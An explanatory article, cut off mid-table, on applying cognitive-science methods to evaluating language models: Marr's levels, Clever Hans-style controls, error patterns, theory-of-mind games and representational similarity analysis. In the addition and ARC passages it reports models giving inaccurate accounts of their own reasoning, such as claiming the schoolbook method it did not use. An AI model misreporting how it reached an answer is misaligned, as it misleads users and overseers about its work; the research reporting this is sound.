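# Cognitive science in the evaluation of neural networks, and whether deployment outpaces understanding

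## What it means to understand a neural network

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. Its behavior depends on the strengths of the connections, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from examples; no programmer chooses them. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text in this way, and most are then trained further to follow instructions. Because nobody designs the weights, the companies that make these models often cannot explain how a model produced a given answer. Cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind, has faced a similar problem for about seventy years, because nobody designed the human mind either, and for much of that time researchers could do little more than observe what people did. Its methods now help to evaluate neural networks, which means finding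 out what they can do and how they do it. Companies are already deploying these networks, and people disagree about how much of this study should come first.

### Training and opacity

A single unit only multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the total and sends the result to later units. A language model takes in text in numerical form and, as *Language models and psychological sciences* describes it, computes the conditional probability of each possible next word, given the words before it. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

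The text itself then supplies the correction. Say that a training passage continues with the word "fox", and that the network gave "fox" a probability of 0.01. The usual measure of error, L, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so about 4.6 here; at a probability of 0.5 it would have been about 0.7. For each weight w the training program calculates how L would change if w rose slightly, written ∂L/∂w, and shifts w a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

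new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The program does this for all the weights and goes on to more text, an enormous number of times. Nowhere in the process does anyone enter a rule of grammar or a method for adding numbers. If the finished network can add, that is because something that yields sums also lowered the error.

Training a neural network produces a very long list of numbers, called weights. The largest models can have more than half a trillion of them, according to Ananthaswamy's *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence*. The company that trained the model can read every weight, change any of them and run the model again, so it does not lack data. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) begins with a thought experiment in which scientists can record an animal's neural activity in as much detail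 as they like and alter it with unlimited precision. People who have a network's weights are more or less in this situation, and they still lack explanations for most of what the network does.

In 2017, Jonas and Kording ran the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on a microprocessor and examined it with the standard tools of neuroscience. One such tool is the tuning curve, which plots how strongly a component responds as some condition varies. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) relates that the chip's components appeared to be selective in the same way as single cells in the sensory cortex. Although the wiring data were complete, these methods did not explain how the chip runs a game. The chip is a useful test because its designers already had an explanation, in terms of instructions and memory, and the measurements did not lead to it.

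People outside the company have far less information about a model. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that many leading developers keep their weights and training data private, so outsiders can only give the model an input and look at the output. Thomas Griffiths, a Princeton psychologist and coauthor of the paper, told Ananthaswamy that cognitive scientists have long been in the same position. Behaviour alone can still be informative. Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* describes how GPT-4, an older model, could decode a message with every letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet but failed when the shift was 12. A program that actually shifted the letters would decode both messages. The 13-place shift is common on the internet and the 12-place shift is rare, which suggests that the model relied on familiarity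 with text shifted by 13 places.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that one has to explain an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the steps and representations the system uses to approximate that solution, where a representation is the pattern of activity that stands for an input or an idea. The implementation level describes how those steps are physically realised. In *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, Ku and colleagues apply this scheme to language models, matching the computational level with existing techniques from computational modelling, the algorithmic level with those from cognitive psychology, and the implementation level with those from neuroscience.

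Marr used the example of a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, and from this alone we can work out that the total will not depend on the order in which the goods are rung up. When someone types "36+59=" into a language model, the problem could be described as either addition or text prediction. Training only penalised the model for poor predictions of text, and a correct sum is what usually follows such a string. We would expect 95 under either description, but the likely mistakes differ. If text prediction shaped the network, it should be less accurate when the right answer is an unusual piece of text. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted errors of this sort from the training goal, and found them without examining the network's internals.

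Arithmetic may still be the right description. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a symbolic system can explain a network's behaviour at the computational level even when nothing inside the network manipulates symbols. It is useful to know that a network approximates arithmetic, however it does so.

The algorithmic question is how the model does the addition. It might have memorised a table of sums, or it might follow the schoolbook method and carry the 1. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked inside one of its models and found neither. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. Researchers cannot settle an algorithmic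 question by asking the model. When a user asked this one how it had reached the answer, it gave the schoolbook explanation. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do them separately.

Other researchers have described the procedure differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and concluded that they represent numbers on a helix. A simplified picture is a coiled spring with ten numbers to each turn. Height along the spring gives a number's size and the angle gives its last digit, so 36 sits directly below 46. The models add by combining angles, as on a clock face. Six tenths of a turn plus nine tenths makes one and a half turns, which points at 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features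 to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that the network computes an approximate answer, then refines it with exact remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. (For example, an odd number divisible by 5 must end in 5.) All three accounts separate rough size from exact remainder. This is encouraging, but it is not a replication, because the teams used different tools and the other two did not examine Anthropic's model.

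The implementation level concerns which parts of the network do this. The 2024 study traced the estimate of size mainly to the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, and the remainders mainly to the attention layers, which carry information from one position to another. In one worked example, layer 33 favoured even numbers, while layer 45 handled remainders after division by 10. The explanation could extend to chips and currents, but few questions about sums would need that detail.

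The layer numbers also expose a weakness in the scheme. "Layer 33 sorts odd from even" describes both a step in the algorithm and its location in the network, and Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls the three levels a leaky abstraction when researchers apply them to language models, because researchers must choose where one level ends and justify that choice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* raises a related concern, cautioning that lax rules for matching internal states to the steps of a procedure will license too many claims about what a network represents. So it is safer to treat Marr's levels as a way of sorting questions than as a discovery about how networks are built. The levels are still useful because people often mistake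 a good answer at one level for an answer at another.

### Explanation, prediction and degrees of understanding

Understanding a system here means being able to explain its behaviour and predict it in new conditions, at a stated level of description. These two abilities usually go together, but it is possible to have one without the other.

Research on reading offers an example of prediction without explanation. Psychologists have long estimated how predictable a word is by asking people to guess it from the words before it. *Language models outperform cloze predictability in a cognitive model of reading* reports that a model of human reading fits the data better when the estimates come from a language model. The researchers call it a fallacy to conclude from this that the language model explains how people read, because wholly different mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs.

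Conversely, researchers can explain a behavior without giving users a way to predict when it will occur. Anthropic's account of why Claude sometimes makes things up is an example. A mechanism inside the model is active by default and leads it to decline questions. A signal associated with familiar names suppresses this mechanism, which allows the model to answer questions about people such as Michael Jordan. Sometimes a name is familiar enough to trigger the signal even though the model has no other facts about the person, and the model gives a false answer. When the researchers activated the signal artificially, the model answered that Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays chess. This is a rather good explanation, but it doesn't tell users which half-familiar names will produce false answers. Someone would have to test the names to find out.

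Understanding is therefore a matter of degree. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a discussion with Narayanan, the computer scientist Mitchell remarks that people built and trained these systems yet do not understand how they work. That is a fair description of the algorithmic level for most of what a model does, but not of the training objective, which developers understand well because they wrote it. For a few behaviours on short inputs, understanding of the algorithm is partial. Anthropic estimated in March 2025 that tracing what happens on a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work, and said that even then its method captured only a fraction of the computation. A claim to understand a model means little unless it specifies which behaviour it covers and at what level.

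### Ability and test score

Most evidence about models comes from tests, and cognitive scientists are wary of inferring abilities directly from test results. They distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does under particular test conditions. A poor score may reflect the phrasing of a question. Ku and colleagues cite work in which models chose between gambles almost rationally when they wrote out their reasoning first. When they did not, they chose erratically, sometimes without regard to the odds. Testing the models in only one of these ways would have given a misleading picture of them.

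A good score can mislead. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a program that stored 8,100 answers in a table would get full marks on any test of two-digit addition but could not answer 136+259. Much of the disagreement over language models is about whether their scores mislead in this way. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a debate in which some attribute the models' successes to human-like capacities and others to shallow pattern matching.

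This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the general ability it is said to measure. Mitchell gives the example of the bar exam. Language models have passed it, but this does not show that they can do the other things we expect of a person who passes. A person who can answer the questions can normally also check whether a case exists, but a network may be able to do one without the other. Narayanan notes that courts have sanctioned a number of lawyers for filing briefs with citations that a chatbot had invented. Knowing the procedure by which a model reached its right answers would help someone judge how far its success extends to other tasks.

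### Stages of deployment

Deployment means putting a system to real work, and it happens in stages that differ in who can use the model and who can study it. In internal use, only the company's staff work with the model, for instance to write code. Limited access extends this to selected customers or outside testers. After a public release, anyone can use the model through a website or a programming interface, but the weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can watch for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it, and the company cannot recall the copies. Publishing the weights is therefore the hardest stage to reverse, but it also allows the most independent study, including work like Kantamneni and Tegmark's, which required access to the inside of their models.

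After a developer releases a model, other companies often build it into their own products, and Narayanan and Mitchell discuss how this affects evaluation. The developer tests general capabilities, whereas a company with a product has particular users with particular requests. According to Narayanan, even two companies with the same purpose may get quite different results.

People disagree about whether understanding must come before deployment or comes partly from it. Those who put understanding first can point out that a test score is weak evidence about untested conditions, and that some releases are irreversible. Others can reply that deployment exposes a model to those conditions, through a variety of people and purposes that no laboratory is likely to think of. Both sides accept that current understanding is partial. They differ on whether it is falling further behind deployment, how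 well test results predict behaviour in use, what testing and use have each revealed, and how much anyone should have to know before a model moves from one stage to the next.

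## How behavioural experiments test what a network does

A behavioural experiment varies one feature of the input while holding the others fixed, to learn what the output depends on. Outsiders can run one, since it requires only a model's answers. Interpreting the results is harder, because a system can often reach the right answer in more than one way. Psychologists who study animals and infants deal with this by adding control conditions, which are versions of the test designed to show whether a subject is succeeding without the ability in question.

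### Clever Hans

Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic, read a clock and recognise playing cards. He answered questions by tapping a hoof. Melanie Mitchell (2025) recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that observers suspected his trainer of signalling to him. But Hans answered correctly even when the trainer was away, and a study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. Removing the trainer was a sensible control, but it did not rule out signals from other questioners.

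In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he tested the horse Hans by varying what the questioner knew. For sums, Pfungst and the horse's owner, von Osten, each whispered a number in Hans's ear, so only Hans heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men knew the total. With number cards, he was right 98% of the time when the questioner could see the card and 8% when no person could. The horse and the task stayed the same, so his answers must have depended on what the questioner knew.

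Pfungst still had to find out how that knowledge reached the horse. He fitted Hans with large blinders, and Hans answered correctly in 6% of the tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, against 89% of those in which he could. Pfungst then watched the questioners closely and saw that they leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. By making these movements on purpose, Pfungst could get whatever answer he liked. He could both produce the behaviour and prevent it, which is better evidence for an explanation than most behavioural experiments give.

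Several controls in the same investigation failed. Von Osten at first supplied blinders that were too small. In 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peeked, and Hans was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which made it look as if the horse didn't need to see. Hans also named the weekday for 4 dates out of 14, but his keeper was present and knew those four. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear him thinking. He ran tests in which he supposedly blocked the sound, and Hans was wrong in 95% of them, as von Osten had predicted. Hans was sometimes right when Pfungst repeated the procedure, so an experimenter who expects a result can evidently help produce it.

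These lessons are easy to forget. In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) complains of reviewing animal studies in which the experimenter set out the choices, watched the animal choose and recorded the choice. He thought too many such papers still got through peer review.

### Helpers and hinderers

Settling a question can take many rounds of controls. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, asked whether babies who cannot yet speak prefer those who help others. The infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try and fail to climb a hill. In one scene a second shape pushed it to the top, and in another a different shape pushed it back down. Afterwards the infants could reach for the helper or the hinderer. According to Medical Xpress (2007), 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper.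 Twelve babies choosing at random would all pick the helper about once in 4,096 attempts, so luck was not a plausible explanation. The researchers also checked for simpler preferences, such as a liking for upward movement, and found no sign of them.

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed a difference that those checks had missed. The climber bounced when it reached the top of the hill but not when it was at the bottom. To test whether the infants simply liked the bouncing, the researchers changed where it happened. When the climber bounced at the top, 12 of 16 infants chose the helper. When it bounced at the bottom, 12 of 16 chose the hinderer, and when it bounced in both places, 8 of 16 chose the helper. In a separate experiment on collisions, they guarded against the kind of unintentional cues Pfungst had found. The parents kept their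 eyes closed, and the experimenter who held out the shapes did not know which one had helped.

Hamlin, the first author of the original study, replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015). Hamlin tested the bouncing against a social cue, whether the climber looked towards its goal, and concluded that the gaze drove the preference. An infant who cannot tell that the climber wants to reach the top has no reason to regard a push as help, and Hamlin's results indicated that the 2012 scenes might not have made that goal clear.

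That was a reasonable defence, but later replications went against the original finding. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin on procedure, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. In 2024 a group from 37 laboratories published a far larger replication. According to the project description of *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, the group chose the hill experiment partly because it was the most widely cited demonstration of social evaluation in infants. Mitchell reports that the group found no significant preference for the helper.

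*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) has since reported a positive result, using a scene with a ball instead of a hill and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be the more sensitive measure. The failed replications are therefore strong evidence against the hill experiment but weaker evidence against the general idea that babies evaluate others, because that experiment is only one way of measuring the ability. After a decade of joint studies by many laboratories, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026) concludes that some findings about infants replicate well and others do not.

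### Principles for testing machines

Mitchell thinks that AI research has too little of this back-and-forth, and she proposes six principles for testing what models can do:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for rival explanations.
3. Vary the test items, to see whether success survives the change.
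4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Distinguish competence from performance.
6. Analyse failures, and take negative results seriously.

She illustrates the first with a photograph of a monkey that appears to be smiling. In monkeys the expression signals terror.

Much of this comes from existing work on infants and animals. The psychologist Michael Frank, in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023), compared language models to children, whom developmental psychologists have long studied without assuming that they share adult concepts. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, in *Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (2025), drew on animal research and used transitive inference as their test case. An example of transitive inference is concluding that A is heavier than C because A is heavier than B and B is heavier than C. If A is an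 elephant and C is a mouse, a model may already have the answer from its training text and get the question right without making the inference. Using made-up objects would prevent this.

Models are in some ways easier to test than infants. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times without earlier attempts affecting its answers, whereas Scarf and colleagues had to exclude 11 infants who did not finish the session. But a language model may well have been trained on the developmental psychology literature. Mitchell points out that test questions often appear in training data. Even when the exact question is absent, a model may be able to piece together an answer from similar ones, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval.

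Models are sensitive to wording, so de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, used 30 versions of each task, combining three paraphrases of the instructions with ten formats. They recorded both the answer the model wrote and the probability it assigned to the correct answer, because the two can diverge. They regard any single experiment as relatively weak evidence, since the result may be an artefact of the materials. Agreement between different kinds of experiment is more convincing.

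The fifth principle has a long history in research on infants. Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about nine months do not search for a toy under a cloth, and he inferred that they do not know the toy still exists. Later researchers argued that the babies may know it exists but forget to search or lack the coordination to do so. Mitchell cites a parallel finding by Hu and Frank in 2024. Several small language models did badly when asked whether sentences were grammatical, even though the probabilities they assigned to sentences distinguished grammatical ones from ungrammatical ones. The models failed because answering a question about grammar requires more than making that distinction.

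### Predicting errors from training

Researchers can also predict a model's errors from its training goal, as McCoy and colleagues did for GPT-4 in "Embers of Autoregression". Autoregression means next-token prediction, and the "embers" are the traces that this training leaves in the model.

Their argument uses Bayes' rule. Suppose that someone gives a model a list of words and asks how many there are. The model has to produce the most probable output given the input, and the rule breaks that probability down:

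P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

The last term, P(input), is the same for every answer under consideration, so P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). To compare two answers, we can divide one by the other:

P(30 | list) / P(29 | list) = [P(list | 30) / P(list | 29)] × [P(30) / P(29)]

The first bracket is the evidence from the list. The second is how much more often 30 occurs than 29 as an output, regardless of the list.

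Suppose a model is asked how many words are in a list of 29, and its rough evidence from the list favours 29 over 30 by 3 to 1. Suppose also that 30, being a round number, is ten times as common in text. The combined odds are then 1/3 × 10, or about 3.3 to 1 in favour of 30, so the model answers 30 and is wrong. If the list had 30 words and the evidence favoured 30 by 3 to 1, the combined odds would be 3 × 10, or 30 to 1, and the model would be right, even though its evidence was no better. To get the 29-word list right, it would need evidence stronger than 10 to 1. Someone who counts the words carefully has evidence so strong that the popularity of 30 makes no difference.

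GPT-4 behaved much like this. It counted correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29. A list of 30 is, if anything, harder to count than a list of 29, so task difficulty cannot explain the gap. McCoy and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one, even though the same fixed rules decode both.

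Bayes' rule describes, at Marr's computational level, what a good predictor of text would do with uncertain evidence. These results don't show that GPT-4 applies the rule internally. People have the same bias and sometimes misread a rare word as a common one.

These percentages are now out of date, since GPT-4 came out in 2023. In 2024 the same group repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. o1 did much better, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct output was a probable one. The formula also suggests that a model could avoid the problem by writing and running a short program to count the words, because the evidence would then be exact and the frequency of 30 would no longer matter.

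### The dispute over analogies

Running code became important in a debate about whether language models can reason by analogy. In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, beat people on three of four tests of analogy and came close on the fourth. One test used strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? Most people answer pqrt, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

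GPT-3 may have found the same rule, or it may have relied on the many alphabetical sequences in its training text. Mitchell and her collaborator Martha Lewis tested which was true by changing the alphabet. In some problems they told the solver that certain letters had swapped places, and in others they replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. In an invented example, e and k trade places, so the alphabet starts a, b, c, d, k, f. If abc changes to abd, then bcd should change to bck, but a solver that relies on the usual alphabet will answer bce. People did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse on the altered ones. The same thing happened in most cases when they altered the other tests, which used grids of digits and short stories.

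Webb and colleagues replied that the new alphabets had introduced a second difficulty. A solver has to find a letter's place in an unfamiliar list, and language models are bad at keeping track of positions, whether or not they can work out the analogy. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it could solve the altered problems.

This argument has the same form as the one about Piaget's hidden toys, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks the models merely copied familiar strings. Code can look up the letter after d, but the model first has to work out that this is the letter it needs. The argument is less effective as a defence of the 2023 claim. People managed the strange alphabets without a computer, and no one could have told from GPT-3's high scores that its success might depend on the usual order of the letters. Trouble with positions in a list also would not explain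 why the models did worse on altered stories. The remaining dispute is over how much of the work around an analogy should count as part of the ability, and further testing alone will not settle it.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Lewis and Mitchell changed the problems to find out how the models were solving them. Researchers can also ask the solver which rule it used, as Mitchell's group did with puzzles based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test devised by François Chollet. Each puzzle presents a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to rely on basic concepts such as objects, small numbers and simple shapes. An early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had scored 87.5% on one set of ARC puzzles.

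The group gave o3, versions of Claude and Gemini, and human volunteers a simpler collection called ConceptARC, in which each puzzle is based on a single concept such as "inside and outside", and asked for both the finished grid and the rule in words. When their grids were right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time and people about 90% of the time. If a model and a person each solved 80 puzzles out of 100, the usual scoring would rank them equal, but at these rates the model would have stated the intended rule for about 56 puzzles and the person for about 72.

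Some of the other rules were wrong and gave the right grid by luck. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 stated a rule that ignored orientation and did not fit the examples, yet its grid was correct. Other rules fitted the examples but missed the concept. The models received the grids as numbers, with 2 for red and 8 for light blue, and on the same puzzle Gemini gave a rule based on the size of those numbers, which a person looking at the colours could not have thought of. The rule fitted all the examples, although Gemini's grid was wrong. Mitchell concludes that accuracy alone may overestimate how well these models reason abstractly, and that we need to know which rules they use to predict how they will handle new problems.

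A model's account of its own reasoning may be false, as it was when Anthropic's model claimed to have added two numbers by the schoolbook method. Mitchell answers that the stated rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced, including the incorrect ones. This is some reassurance, but a rule invented afterwards to suit the grid would match it just as well, so the match doesn't show which came first. Mitchell calls such reports only a first approximation.

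The study also found the opposite mismatch. When the models received the puzzles as images, they did badly, but in some cases they stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it, for instance because they had misjudged the grid's dimensions. Scoring by accuracy therefore gave too much credit for some right answers and too little for some wrong ones.

### What errors reveal about processing

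Psychologists have learned a good deal about human vision by studying where it slows down or goes wrong. In a visual search experiment, a person looks for one item among many. A red circle among green circles seems to pop out, and finding it takes about as long among forty items as among four. A red circle among green circles and red squares has no single feature that distinguishes it, so the viewer has to look for the right combination of colour and shape, which takes longer the more items there are. The usual explanation is that people register single features across the whole scene at once, but need attention to join the features of each object.

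In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem* (2024), Campbell, Rane and colleagues adapted this experiment for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and measured accuracy instead of response time. Adding items had little effect on accuracy when the target differed from the other items in a single feature, but lowered it when the target was defined by a combination of features. If the models were simply bad at crowded pictures, accuracy should have fallen in both cases. The difference suggests that the models have trouble keeping track of which colour goes with which shape. A single average score for image questions would not have revealed this.

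Error patterns can be harder to interpret than this. De Langis and colleagues gave six open models a text version of the flanker task, in which participants respond only to the middle letter of a string. The middle letter and its neighbours map to the same response in "XXCXX" and to different responses in "BBCBB". The models were nearly perfect when the responses matched but scored about 40 to 60% when they conflicted, compared with about 93 to 96% for people.

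The researchers suggest that the models cannot ignore a distraction, but they also point out that the models may have difficulty with the idea of a centre. There were only two possible responses, so scores of 40 to 60% are roughly what guessing would produce, whereas a model that always followed the neighbouring letters would have got every conflicting string wrong. Asking the models just to name the middle letter would help to separate the two explanations. These were fairly small models from 2024, answering without written reasoning, so the scores don't indicate how well the best systems do now.

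### Reasoning about other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. A common test of it is the false-belief story. For example, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a shelf. The person or model being tested must then say where Anna will look for them. Answering "in the drawer" requires keeping Anna's belief separate from the facts. Language models often match or exceed human scores on such stories, but Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, note that the models have also failed after simple changes to the wording. Versions of these stories are common in the psychological literature, so a model may score well partly because it is familiar with them.

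Sohail and colleagues had models and people play games in which success depends on anticipating an opponent. In one, the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Each model or person played the employee for 150 rounds against a computer program that tracked the player's habits and accounted for how its own past choices would affect what the player expected. On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned an average of 0.545 per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, earned 0.371 and chose to work in only about 5% of rounds. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its earnings rose to 0.556.

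The instruction may have helped GPT-4.1 by making it think about its opponent, since its predictions were better than chance. This explanation fits Gemini 2.0 Flash less well, because the same instruction raised its earnings by more than half although its predictions were significantly worse than chance. Players who switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so part of the benefit may have come from breaking a rigid habit, without any insight into the employer. A control in which the models simply varied their choices would test this.

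The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. The researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because models tend to favour certain moves in the ordinary version. GPT-5 scored above the human average against all three programs, and it did better as the programs grew more sophisticated, whereas people did slightly worse. But the models could see the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three seconds to choose and no record of earlier rounds. People might also have played better with more time and a way to take notes. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving models and people the same history would have strengthened their claims.

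To learn how the players chose, the researchers wrote several possible strategies as equations and checked which best predicted the recorded choices. For GPT-5 in the inspection game, the best predictor was a strategy that accounts for how one's own moves will influence the opponent. As a stricter test, they then simulated a player that followed the equations. The simulated player worked about as often as GPT-5 and earned about as much, but it switched between moves in 43% of rounds, against 53% for GPT-5. The equations therefore capture part of GPT-5's behaviour, but they reveal little about how the network produces it.

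### Comparing models and people at scale

Most of these experiments involved a handful of models and one kind of task. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for running many experiments at once. CogGym stores each experiment in a standard format, so that people and models receive closely matched instructions and response options. The first version covers 258 experiments from 100 published papers, mostly on common-sense reasoning about objects and people. An AI system drafts the conversion and a researcher checks it against the original, which takes about an hour per experiment. This saves time, which is important when new models appear every few weeks.

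The researchers tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of the questions, such as how much blame someone deserves for an accident, have no correct answer, so the main score measures how closely a model's average answers follow those of people. This score, R², is the square of the correlation between the two sets of averages, with a maximum of 1. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 with images and 0.43 with video. For comparison, the researchers randomly split the human participants in half and compared the two groups. After a correction for the smaller groups, the scores were 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92.

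Larger models came closer to human answers, but progress was much slower than on mathematics and coding tests over the same period. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because computers can check answers in mathematics and code, which makes them easier to train on. They also consider whether the models might differ from people because they perform better. Only 11 of the 258 experiments reported accuracy, and on those Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73 and people 0.79, a difference that was not significant. This is evidence against that explanation, but it comes from few experiments.

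Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had seen the experiments before. Given only the materials, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the source paper exactly in 29 of 175 cases, but its answers were not significantly closer to the human ones when it recalled the title better. This check is limited, because a model could have learned a paper's results without being able to produce its title. The team also reran 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new human averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. This gap is smaller than the one in the split-half comparison.

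R² also measures only how closely two sets of numbers fit a straight line, whatever the line's slope. Suppose that people rate the blame in three stories at 20, 50 and 80. A model that gives 40, 50 and 60 scores a perfect 1, although it barely distinguishes the stories. So does a model that gives 80, 50 and 20, which reverses the order. Wu and colleagues partly guard against this with a second measure, which compares the full spread of answers and gives 0 for a perfect match. The best result for text was 0.10, compared with 0.05 between the two halves of the human group.

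Both measures leave out much of what the original experiments were designed to test. Many of those experiments, like Pfungst's, compare conditions that differ in a single respect, and a summary score does not show whether a model responded to that difference. Even within a single paper, the same model may match people closely on one experiment and hardly at all on the next. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly infers what a character wants but not how hard it would be for the character to get it. Finding such cases requires examining the individual conditions, which they leave to future work.

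## How researchers study a network's internal representations

The results of behavioural experiments often fit more than one explanation. Researchers who have a network's weights can also examine its activity. As the network processes an input, each unit produces a number called its activation. The list of activations at one layer is that layer's representation of the input. Representational analysis is the study of how similar these lists are for different inputs, what information they contain and what happens when someone changes them. Asking the model which things are alike gives the weakest evidence about the inside of a network, and altering its activity to see whether its answers change gives the strongest.

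### Asking which things are alike

Psychologists learn how people organise a set of items by asking them to rate how similar each pair is. A procedure called multidimensional scaling then places the items on a map, with similar ones close together. Colours form a wheel that runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red.

A language model can rate the similarity of pairs in the same way. Ku and colleagues describe work that collected such ratings for six kinds of perception, including colour and musical pitch. GPT-3 rated two notes as less similar the further apart they were, but its ratings rose again at an octave. A map that fits both patterns is a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each note is directly above the same note an octave lower. People's ratings also produce a helix.

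The result is surprising because these models learned mostly from text, although books about music do explain that notes an octave apart sound alike. The ratings show only how a model's answers fit together, so they do not establish that anything inside the network is arranged as a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark could say that their models represented numbers on a helix because they had examined the activations.

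Outsiders can collect similarity ratings even when a model's weights are private. But developers often train such models to answer carefully, so direct questions may reveal little. To get around this, Ku and colleagues borrowed an indirect test from research on prejudice. When they asked GPT-4 outright whether women are poor at management, it advised against stereotyping. But when they asked it to match words such as "home", "wedding", "office" and "salary" with either Julia or Ben, it often matched the domestic words with Julia and the office words with Ben.

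### Representational similarity analysis

Researchers cannot compare a network's activity with a brain's part by part, because no unit in the network corresponds to a particular brain cell. Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues made influential in 2008, avoids this problem. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that the method describes each system by the distances between the patterns of activity that different stimuli produce. Two systems are alike if they treat the same pairs of stimuli as similar and the same pairs as different. *Representational maps in the brain* reports that Kriegeskorte's group used the method to compare people with monkeys, even though the human data were brain scans and the monkey data were recordings from single cells.

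The first step is to show both systems the same images and calculate, for every pair of images i and j,

d(i,j) = 1 − corr(x_i, x_j)

where x_i is the pattern of activity for image i and corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The distance d is 0 when two patterns rise and fall together across the units, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are opposite. Suppose that four units respond to a dog with activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and to a cat with 1, 2, 4 and 3. The correlation is 0.8, so d is 0.2.

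The second step compares the two tables of distances. Researchers usually compare the order of the distances instead of their sizes, because the two tables may use different scales. They rank the n pairs in each table from most to least similar. If δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks, and no pairs tie, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 when the order is the same in both tables and −1 when one order reverses the other.

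The following example is invented. People have rated four photographs, and two networks have processed them. The ranks are in brackets.

| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 0.10 (1) | 0.20 (2) | 0 (1.5) |
| car and truck | 0.20 (2) | 0.10 (1) | 0 (1.5) |
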